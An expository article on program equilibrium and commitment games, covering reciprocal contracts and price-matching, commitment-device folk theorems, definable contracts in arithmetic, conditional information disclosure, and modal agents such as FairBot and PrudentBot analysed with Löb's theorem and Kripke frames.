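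Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that a machine can play rationally if the players consider only a natural class of solvable games and only opponents who use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Many other combinations of games and opponents also allow rational play, but no single algorithm is rational on all of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a program that always chooses the opera is a best reply to its own copy but not to a program that always chooses football. A program that simulates its opponent and picks the same event is a best reply to both of these programs, but never finishes against its own copy.

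### Which payoffs the extra power adds

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing-complete language adds no new equilibrium payoffs. Text comparison already reaches the whole four-sided region, and DefectBot still guarantees at least 0 in the larger language. The old equilibria also survive, because any newly available program has a different text and is punished in the same way. However, more programs can now support an outcome, since files with different labels, files on a list, and files with different variable names can cooperate.

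Two DefectBots also remain an equilibrium, so computing power does not help the players choose a good outcome. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, does use computability to rule out every outcome except the best one, but only in games where one outcome is best for both players. He also assumes that the players exchange messages first and that their strategies are subject to small computable disturbances. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no outcome that is best for both, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

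In some other games the set of payoffs does grow. With three or more players, programs that can read a third player's probabilities can punish that player more harshly, as in the betting game where the loss rose from 1/4 to 1/2. Two players can also simulate a shared coin toss if they can randomise which file they submit. In the Battle of the Sexes, each player tosses a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into a file whose text is otherwise agreed. Each program checks that the opponent's file is one of the two agreed versions, then chooses the opera if the digits match and football if they differ. Each player earns 3/2 on average.

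A player who favours one digit gains nothing, because the other player's digit is still random. In Tennenholtz's language, player 2 could break a similar scheme by submitting a third version of the file that always led to football. Here player 1's program can detect that the third version is not on the list and respond by choosing the opera with probability 2/3, which limits player 2's expected payoff to 2/3.

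## Contracts that refer to other contracts

Economists arrived at games of this kind by thinking about contracts instead of software. In their version, each player submits a commitment, and the player's action depends on the commitments that the others submit. The commitment might be an advertisement, a tax law or a lawyer's instructions. Somebody must still decide what these documents may contain and which actions follow from them, and that decision does the job of the programming language. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

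### "I match whoever matches me"

Many shops promise to match any lower price that a competitor offers. *An Experimental Examination of CompetitorBased Price Matching Guarantees* credits Salop (1986) with pointing out that this promise, which looks like a favour to customers, removes the competitor's reason to cut prices. If the other shop matches a price cut at once, the cut wins no customers, so both shops can keep prices high without a formal agreement.

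Evidence on how the guarantees work in practice is mixed. According to *Price Matching in Online Retail* (Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco, 2023), Zhuo found in 2017 that they can raise market prices significantly, but the finding is consistent with price discrimination (charging some customers more than others) as well as collusion. *Bundling and Price-Matching in Competitive Complementary Goods Markets* (2026) cites other studies in which guarantees strengthen competition by encouraging customers to search. *Price–Matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* (Robbiano, 2025) models online shops that track one another's prices automatically. In this model, the guarantees sustain collusion when the shops have equal costs and lead to price discrimination when costs differ.

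An ordinary guarantee refers to a posted price, which anyone can look up. A promise about what the other shop will end up charging is harder to interpret, because that price may depend on a similar promise. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Promises to match each other can instead fit more than one outcome, as with the decision trees of van der Hoek and colleagues.

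*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009 working paper, final version 2012) uses state taxes as an example. People who work in Pennsylvania but live elsewhere pay no Pennsylvania tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. If another state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return. Each state therefore needs a law that exempts residents of states with the same kind of law, so the term "reciprocal law" appears in its own definition.

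One could add "reciprocal" to the list of possible tax laws and stipulate that two states choosing it exempt each other. Peters and Szentes object that this writes the desired outcome into the list. The stipulation also does not cover a law that spells out reciprocity in other words, and it does not help when the two states are supposed to do different things.

### Two firms under three sets of contracts

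Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and set prices in whole dollars. At a price of *p* dollars, customers want 12 − *p* units in total. They buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. A single seller would charge $6 and earn $36, so two firms that both charge $6 earn $18 each.

If a contract can only fix a price, the firms cannot hold the price at $6, because a firm that charges $5 takes the whole market and earns $35. Undercutting is also profitable at every other shared price down to $2, where it raises profit from $10 to $11. In the only equilibria, both firms charge $1 and earn $5.50 each, or both charge $0. Randomising adds no other equilibria, because some firm would always gain by replacing the highest price in use with a lower one.

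Now suppose a firm can post a price and guarantee to match the other's posted price if that is lower. Two firms that post $6 with this guarantee are in equilibrium. If one firm cut its posted price to $5, the other's price would also fall to $5, and the first firm would earn $17.50 instead of $18.

This equilibrium depends on which other advertisements the language allows. Suppose a firm may also post $6 but promise to charge $1 less than the price its competitor posts. The competitor's guarantee responds only to the posted $6, so the undercutting firm sells at $5 and earns $35. Every pair of advertisements still leads to definite prices, but the high prices are no longer an equilibrium.

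A contract that can refer to the other firm's whole contract closes this gap. A reciprocal contract commits the firm to charge $6 if the other firm has submitted the same contract, and $0 otherwise.

| Firm 1's contract | Firm 2's contract | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $1 | Fixed at $1 | $1, $1 | $5.50, $5.50 |
| Fixed at $6 | Fixed at $5 | $6, $5 | $0, $35 |
| Post $6 and match | Post $6 and match | $6, $6 | $18, $18 |
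| Post $6 and match | Fixed at $5 | $5, $5 | $17.50, $17.50 |
| Post $6 and match | Post $6 and undercut | $6, $5 | $0, $35 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | $6, $6 | $18, $18 |
| Reciprocal | Any other | $0, any | $0, $0 |

If firm 2 submits anything other than the reciprocal contract, it faces a price of $0 and earns nothing. Adding new kinds of advertisement to the language therefore cannot break the agreement. Two contracts fixed at $1 also remain an equilibrium, so the firms still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

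*Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) extended this kind of result to markets where customers have private information. In its model, several principals, such as sellers, can make their contracts depend on one another's. If each customer can deal with only one seller, the sellers can collude on the outcome a monopolist would choose.

### Commitments without a text

Kalai and colleagues avoid circular promises by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but never on the action that results from it. Each player has a set of commitment devices. Every device has a response function, which assigns an action to each device that the opponent might choose. If r₁ and r₂ are the response functions of devices d₁ and d₂, the two players' actions are

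R(d₁, d₂) = (r₁(d₂), r₂(d₁)).

R can be any table that lists a pair of actions for each pair of devices. The players choose their devices at the same time and receive the base game's payoffs for the listed actions. A device therefore works like a program, but it can be just a label with no code. No computation has to halt, and every pair of devices has exactly one outcome. Nigel Howard's 1971 metagames avoided circularity with a more complicated construction, an infinite hierarchy in which the rules at each level respond to the opponent's rules one level down.

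In one of their examples, two divorcing spouses can each cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who is always aggressive. With the payoffs of the running game, two flexible lawyers earn their clients 2 each. If one client switches to any other option, the other's flexible lawyer is aggressive, and the client who switched gets at most 0. Flexible lawyers behave much like CliqueBots, except that they recognise a type of lawyer rather than a text.

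The players can also decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues call a device space voluntary if it contains, for every action, a neutral device that simply takes that action, and the opponent's devices cannot tell one neutral device from another. Critch and colleagues describe this option as letting designers choose whether their agents are open-source. This matters in Matching Pennies, where a deterministic program loses to an opponent that reads it. With neutral devices, a player can privately toss a coin and play the side it lands on, without the opponent's device being able to respond to the result.

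### A lottery that neither player controls

Kalai and colleagues use a game called fight-or-relinquish to illustrate the value of randomising over devices. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Fighting guarantees a player at least 2, so the minimax payoff is 2. The players reach the best equal outcome by tossing a shared coin for the right to fight, which gives each of them 5 on average.

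Players do much worse if they randomise independently. If each fights with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*². The maximum is 3 1/8, at *p* = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues give the same figure as the limit of Tennenholtz's theorem in a variant of the game with two styles of fighting.

Their theorem closes the gap by showing that, for every two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single voluntary device space whose equilibria yield every payoff pair that a shared lottery could produce and that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A device in this space has three parts: a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two proposed lotteries are the same, the table uses the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers to draw an outcome from that lottery. Otherwise, both players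 take their fall-back actions.

In fight-or-relinquish, the players could propose a lottery in which each submits a number and the result is the fractional part of the sum. Player 1 fights alone if the result is below 1/2, and player 2 fights alone if it is above. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the result is 0.3 and player 1 fights. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so the other can't change the odds. If a player proposes a different lottery, both players take their fall-back actions. The opponent's fall-back is to fight, so the deviator gets at most 2.

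The two-digit file for the Battle of the Sexes was a small example of this device. Both require that players can randomise over what they submit and that the outcome can depend on both submissions together. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover these payoffs because it applies only to equilibria in which each player chooses a program without randomising.

When the punishment is random, the opponent's device must not see which punishment the player has drawn. In the variant with two styles, a player punishes by choosing a style at random, and an opponent who knew the choice could respond to it. The table prevents this because no device can condition on the fall-back action, which affects the outcome only when the player takes it. With more than two players, the same lottery lets several punishers coordinate their actions, which would make the punishment harsher in the earlier betting game.

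The theorem uses an infinite set of devices, but a finite set is enough if the agreed probabilities are all multiples of some fraction 1/*n*. Kalai and colleagues also sketch a proof that, when the payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set can exactly reach every payoff pair only if the region of those pairs is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The region for the running Prisoner's Dilemma is not such a rectangle, so no finite set of devices reaches all of it.

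Kalai and colleagues do not say where the devices come from, and they acknowledge that the players must coordinate on one of many equilibria. They compare this to a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if the buyer and the seller sign the same contract. They expect people to coordinate by talking beforehand.

### Contracts written in arithmetic

A table of devices can support good outcomes because its designer can include whatever devices the players need. Peters and Szentes wanted a set of contracts that did not depend on the game. Their contracts are formulas in the language of arithmetic. Each finite text has a number, called its Gödel code, so a contract can be a function of the codes of the other players' contracts. The contract outputs a set of permitted actions, and the player chooses one of them after everyone has submitted a contract.

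A function is definable if some formula is true of exactly its input-output pairs. For example, the function that gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers is defined by the formula "*y* is 0 or 1, and there is a *z* such that 2*z* = *x* + *y*".

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Peters and Szentes use the trick from Kleene's recursion theorem in a formula instead of a program. The formula has a gap for a Gödel code, and filling it with the formula's own code gives a contract under which a player cooperates only if the other player signs the same contract. With one gap for each player, contracts can also refer to one another, so players with different roles can sign different contracts. A judge doesn't need to know about Gödel codes in advance, because the contract can include the rule for calculating them.

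When the players have no private information, the theorem covers outcomes in which everyone takes a definite action. Such an outcome is supportable if and only if each player gets at least the minimax payoff, calculated with definite actions. This condition is necessary because a player can always sign a contract that permits every action, read the others' commitments, and choose a best reply. In Matching Pennies this minimax payoff is 1 for each player, but the two payoffs always add up to 0, so no such outcome is supportable. If players may also randomise over contracts, they can write the lottery of Kalai and colleagues in arithmetic, provided its probabilities are rational numbers.

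Peters and Szentes prefer definable functions to programs because a program may fail to halt. A definable function has a value for every input, even when no program can compute the function. For example, a contract could take the opponent's code *n* and require cooperation if program number *n* runs forever and defection if it halts. The contract always requires one of the two actions, but a judge might never find out which.

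Peters and Szentes also claim that a definable contract can cooperate with every contract that represents a particular function, however it is worded. This is true when the opponent's contract is a program, because "these two programs give the same output on every input" is a statement of arithmetic. It is false for definable contracts in general, for the same reason that no program can recognise every program equivalent to itself. The folk theorem doesn't depend on this claim, because its contracts only compare codes. Peters and Szentes note that a computer could run those contracts.

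### When players know different things

A player's type is their private information, such as their costs or military strength. Commitments can reveal types, which is sometimes useful. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both be there to dig it up. Each lives in a different one of these places and knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot communicate, so if they act separately, they get it at most two times in three.

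Now each person can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays at home, or a "flexible" one. The flexible device goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each person chooses "stubborn" exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

In other games, a player who reveals their type gives the other player a reason to back out. Peters and Szentes give an example in which only the row player knows which of two equally likely games the players are in. The payoffs in one of them are as follows, with the row player's first.

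| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |

The other game is the mirror image, with a₁ and a₂ swapped and b₁ and b₂ swapped. The players would like to choose a₁ and b₁ in this game and a₂ and b₂ in the other, which would give them 3 each. A mediator could arrange this by asking the row player which game it is and then instructing both players. The row player would get only 2 by lying. If the column player refused to take part, the two would play without a mediator, and the column player's expected payoff would be 5/2.

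Without a mediator, the column player's contract must learn the game from the row player's contract. But the column player can sign a contract that permits both actions, read the row player's contract, and then choose. Suppose the row player punishes this by playing a₁ with probability π in the game shown. The column player then gets 4 − π from b₁ and 5π − 1 from b₂. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at π = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. Since this exceeds 3, the agreement fails.

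Peters and Szentes prove that tailoring the punishment to whatever the deviator signs doesn't help, and here definability is essential to their argument. Suppose that, for every punishment, there were some commitment that the deviator could not combine with it. The deviator could then write a contract that refers to the others' response to that same contract and adopts the commitment that supposedly cannot accompany that response. This is a contradiction, so some fixed punishment is available whatever the deviator commits to. The argument needs the others' contracts to give a definite response to every text, which definable functions always do.

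Peters and Szentes (2012) conclude that contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a mediator can. The 2009 version identifies an exception, which arises when the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type. A deviator then gains nothing by reading the others' types, so contracts can support every outcome the mediator can.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) studies commitment devices that players choose after learning their own types. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, incentive compatible (no type gains by posing as another), and interim individually rational (each type gets at least what the other players can hold it to when it does not know their types).

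The mediator's outcome in the example meets all three conditions, so it is an equilibrium outcome in Forges's model. Definable contracts cannot support it because a deviator in the Peters and Szentes model can read the row player's type before acting. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, add that Forges avoids an infinite regress by restricting the contracts that players may use.

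With complete information, commitments in a single game support the same payoffs as endless repetition. This equivalence also fails when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers a class of games with private information in which players decide, for example, whether to pay for something that benefits everyone. In these games, cooperative agreements in the single game can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, as well as some that repetition cannot support.

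### Disclosing only to a partner

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes the need for incentive compatibility by using devices that can reveal a player's type and make that disclosure depend on the other players' devices. Disclosures must be truthful, as when inspectors visit a military base. The paper's example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, is a dispute between two countries over territory. It leaves the quantities general, so the numbers below are illustrative.

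The territory is worth 1, and a war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 is weak with probability 0.8 and would then win a war with probability 0.3. If it is strong, it would win with probability 0.7. War is therefore worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. Only country 2 knows which it is. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace but leaves country 1 only 0.4. Offering 0.2 satisfies only a weak opponent, but gives country 1 an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and the countries fight whenever country 2 is strong.

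If country 2 is strong, it could prove this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.6, which is what war is already worth to country 2, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out.

No peace agreement meets Forges's conditions here either. A weak country 2 would claim to be strong if that got it a larger share, so both types must get the same share, which has to be at least 0.6. That would leave country 1 with at most 0.4, less than the 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 it would get by fighting from the start.

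With conditional disclosure, country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1 has submitted the agreed device, so country 1 can't learn the weak point by submitting a different one. The agreed device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to give country 2 a share of 0.65 if country 2 is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The countries never fight. A strong country 2 gets more than the 0.6 it would expect from war, a weak one gets the same as before, and country 1's average rises from 0.68 to 0.71.

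Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of their game are exactly the feasible and interim individually rational ones. This is possible because the devices' disclosure is verifiable, so a weak country cannot pass for a strong one, and conditional, so a deviator learns nothing that would lessen the punishment. The theorem also assumes a random signal that all the players can see.

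Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the devices in this theorem, like CliqueBot, cooperate only with the devices the players agreed on. They therefore also describe programs, based on Oesterheld's, that run one another to see what they will do.

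## Modal agents, which act on what they can prove

Devices like CliqueBot cooperate only with devices that the players agreed on beforehand. A player can do without such an agreement by submitting a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues built a language of such programs and called them modal agents. (The worked matches and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

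### Peano Arithmetic, the box and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

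PA can also express statements about programs, because every text has a Gödel code and the steps of a computation then become operations on numbers. If a program halts with a certain output, PA can prove this by working through the steps. Proofs are texts too, so for any sentence φ there is an arithmetical sentence which states that some number is the code of a PA proof of φ. Logicians write this sentence as □φ, read "φ is provable", and it can appear in PA's own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes it from PA ⊢ φ, which is a claim about PA from outside it, that a proof of φ exists.

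Three facts about the box are enough for what follows:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ.
- PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then ψ is provable.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ. PA therefore can't prove □φ → φ for every φ, since it would then prove every sentence. As Levine points out, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the sentence □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "PA is consistent". So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

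The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Inside PA, assume □ψ. Then □(□ψ → φ) follows from the equivalence, and □□ψ follows from the third fact. Together they give □φ, and so φ. Thus PA proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By the first fact it also proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

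### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. Its definition refers to FairBot itself, using the same self-reference technique as CliqueBot. Against CooperateBot, it finds a short proof and cooperates. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, there is no such proof for DefectBot or CliqueBot, so FairBot defects against both. Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with it.

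No ordinary program can follow this definition in full. A program can check possible proofs one by one, but it will search forever if the proof it needs does not exist. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore treat FairBot as an idealised program with access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether a formal system proves a given sentence. They also write agents as formulas of arithmetic with a gap for the opponent's Gödel code. An agent cooperates if the completed formula is true and defects if it is false, so every match has a result. A FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program.

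Suppose two programmers write FairBot separately. Let A be the sentence "program 1 cooperates with program 2", and B the sentence "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Barasz and colleagues give a five-line proof that both are true, and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Definitions of the two programs |
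| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

In line 1, □B → A holds because program 1 cooperates whenever PA proves that program 2 cooperates with it. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires. Line 5 means that PA proves both A and B. Each program looks for one of these proofs, so both cooperate and each player earns 2.

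Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots by supplying the proof they need to cooperate. Mutual defection would otherwise seem just as consistent, since two FairBots that find no proof both defect. The result favours cooperation only because a FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate. If a program instead defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then two of these programs defect against each other. The same five lines prove this, with "defects" in place of "cooperates" in A and B.

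The argument doesn't depend on the text of either program, so a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one specified in recursion theory, as LaVictoire and colleagues note. The programs can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as each system proves everything that PA proves. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and another that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The five-line argument still works because any PA proof is also a proof in both systems.

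Cooperating with another FairBot is therefore easier than being unexploitable, which requires a sound system. For example, an opponent could cooperate if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defect. The system with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that this opponent cooperates. A FairBot that uses that system therefore cooperates and earns −1, while the opponent defects and earns 3.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes an alternative by Andrew Critch that replaces Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. Let x be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if PA proves □x → x. These definitions give □(□x → x) → x. By the lemma, PA then proves x, and the lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence. Since x implies □x → x, the second fact about the box gives □x → □(□x → x), and therefore □x → x. PA thus proves the sentence both programs check for,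 so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only when it proves x, so these programs still cooperate only if PA proves that both do.

### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into a more harmful form but almost certainly won't, so it corresponds to CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to spread the virus in return.

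Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with X only if it passes two tests:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The second test screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and it can't be exploited, for the same reason that FairBot can't.

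### Computing a match along a chain of worlds

FairBot and PrudentBot decide only by what is provable about their opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose action is determined by such a formula. The formula may mention how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards certain simpler modal agents, but only inside a box. An agent that consults no third party has rank 0, and an agent has a higher rank than any agent it consults.

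| Agent | Cooperates with opponent Z exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| FairBot | □(Z cooperates with FairBot) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □(Z cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → Z defects against DefectBot) | 1 |

The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. It appears in PrudentBot's formula because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies that sentence.

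We can work out who cooperates with whom without searching for proofs, by using "possible worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with an arrow from each world to every lower-numbered one. Logicians call such a diagram a Kripke frame. A sentence □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. From world 1 upwards, □⊥ is false.

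The opponent's actions appear only inside boxes, so an agent's action at one world depends only on actions at lower worlds, and one can work out the actions from world 0 upwards. A boxed sentence can change from true to false at higher worlds, but never back again. The agents' actions must therefore eventually stop changing, and these final actions are the ones they really take. PA proves a sentence about such a match if it is true at every world, PA+1 if it is true from world 1 upwards, and PA+2 if it is true from world 2 upwards.

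| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false | 0, 0 |
| PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false | 3, −1 |

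For FairBot against itself, the formula is □(FairBot cooperates with FairBot). It is true at world 0, which makes it true at world 1, and so on up the chain. This induction corresponds to Löb's theorem. For PrudentBot against DefectBot, the first test requires DefectBot to cooperate at every lower world. DefectBot never cooperates, so the test fails at every world except world 0.

When PrudentBot plays itself, its second test contains the sentence "if PA is consistent, then PrudentBot defects against DefectBot". This sentence is true at world 0 because □⊥ is true there, and true from world 1 upwards because PrudentBot does defect there. The second test therefore succeeds at every world, and the first test succeeds at each world in turn, as FairBot's does. Against CooperateBot, the first test always succeeds. The sentence in the second test becomes "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects",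 which is true only at world 0, so the second test succeeds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 upwards.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes such matches efficiently. A match whose formulas contain ten different boxed sentences settles by world 10, because each boxed sentence can change truth value at most once.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

Suppose PrudentBot's second test used PA instead of PA+1. Against a copy of itself, the modified PrudentBot would need a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect against DefectBot, because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that it lacks such a proof, since that would mean proving its own consistency. In terms of worlds, the copy cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the second test fails from world 1 upwards and both programs defect.

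The modified PrudentBot would also defect against FairBot, because FairBot likewise cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. Using PA+1 avoids this problem because the second test then ignores world 0.

Barasz and colleagues point out that a still stronger system in PrudentBot's second test would let it cooperate with more agents at no risk. For example, a FairBot that searches PA+1 instead of PA cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 upwards. PA+1 therefore can't prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the standard PrudentBot and this FairBot defect against each other. They would both cooperate if PrudentBot's second test used PA+2.

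### What modal agents can and cannot tell apart

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that both take the same action. They prove that a modal agent acts the same way towards any two behaviourally equivalent opponents. The agent's formula refers only to how its opponent acts, so if PA proves that Y and Z always act alike, replacing Y with Z in the formula cannot change which of its boxed sentences are provable. CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy but not with an equivalent program whose text differs, so it is not a modal agent.

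This result does not conflict with Rice's theorem. A modal agent never has to decide whether two programs are equivalent, and its oracle answers questions that no ordinary program can always answer. The result also covers only provable equivalence. For example, an agent that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and otherwise defects will always defect, like DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. A modal agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves its opponent defects would therefore cooperate with DefectBot and defect against this agent.

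Another theorem explains why PrudentBot consults DefectBot. If an agent X consults no third party and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too, and X's formula depends on nothing else about its opponent, so it gives the same result for both.

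An agent that doesn't refer to third parties can still defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with its own copy. Consider an agent that cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates with it but PA doesn't, and defects otherwise. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the agent defects against it. Against its own copy, the agent defects at world 0 and cooperates from world 1 upwards, so PA+1 proves the cooperation but PA doesn't. FairBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, defects against this agent, and both players earn 0.

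### One outcome, several or none

Van der Hoek and colleagues also let players' strategies refer to one another's actions, but without a box around the reference. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they construct cases with zero to four coherent outcomes, meaning outcomes that fit every player's conditions. Putting each condition inside a box always leaves exactly one outcome. In the table, "boxed" means that the player acts on a condition only if PA proves it.

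| Conditions | Coherent outcomes without boxes | Result with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Each player cooperates if that same player cooperates | All four | Both cooperate |
| Player 1 cooperates if both cooperate, and player 2 defects if both defect | All except player 1 cooperating alone | Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates |
| Each player cooperates if the other does | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both cooperate |
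| Player 1 copies player 2, and player 2 does the opposite of player 1 | None | Both defect |

In the last row, player 1 cooperates if PA proves that player 2 does, and player 2 cooperates if PA proves that player 1 defects. Both cooperate at world 0. At world 1, player 2 switches to defection because player 1 cooperated at world 0. Player 1 switches at world 2 because player 2 defected at world 1, and nothing changes after that.

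Van der Hoek and colleagues guarantee a single coherent outcome when the players' decisions do not depend on one another in a circle. That condition excludes two players who each cooperate if the other does. Modal agents allow this circular dependence, because the box operator makes each agent's action at a world depend only on actions at lower worlds.

A unique result can still be a bad one. In the second row, player 2 defects only if there is a proof of mutual defection, so it gets −1. Another drawback is that modal agents need an oracle, whereas the strategies of van der Hoek and colleagues are finite decision trees.

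### JustBot and the limits of the modal language

Modal agents are deterministic, so a match between them has only four possible outcomes. A player who cooperates alone gets −1 and would do better by switching to DefectBot. The equilibria among modal agents therefore give only two payoff pairs, (2, 2) and (0, 0), while programs that compare text and randomise their actions can reach the whole four-sided region. Whether a cooperative pair is an equilibrium can also depend on which other programs the language contains.

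Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot has a different text from FairBot, but it applies the same test, so it takes the same action against every opponent. Two JustBots cooperate, because PA proves that JustBot cooperates with FairBot.

Two JustBots are in equilibrium if only modal agents are available. Suppose one player switches from JustBot to another modal agent Z. The opponent's JustBot cooperates only if Z cooperates with FairBot, and in that case Z must also cooperate with JustBot, because FairBot and JustBot are behaviourally equivalent. So no modal agent can defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates, and neither player can earn more than 2 by switching.

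Suppose the language gains one program, which cooperates if its opponent's text is exactly FairBot's and otherwise defects. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. JustBot's text differs from FairBot's, so the new program defects against it and earns 3. The two JustBots are no longer in equilibrium, although matches between the old programs have the same results.

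Two FairBots are still an equilibrium when the same program is added. The new program and FairBot cooperate with each other, so a player who switches to the new program still earns 2. FairBot and JustBot act identically against every opponent, so they differ in stability only because an opponent can tell their texts apart and treat them differently.

### Equilibria that survive every addition

FairBot's stability follows from a general lemma. If a program X cooperates with its own copy and no possible program can exploit X, then two copies of X are in equilibrium in every language that contains X.

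The reason is the same one Duclaux and colleagues give for two DupocBots. No deterministic program can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable program, and staying with X already earns 2. This holds for any program someone might add to the language.

The same argument works for a switch to a program that randomises, provided that X cooperates only with opponents that are certain to cooperate. The player who switches then gets 2 if X cooperates and at most 0 if X defects. Randomising over several programs gives an average of such payoffs, which also cannot exceed 2.

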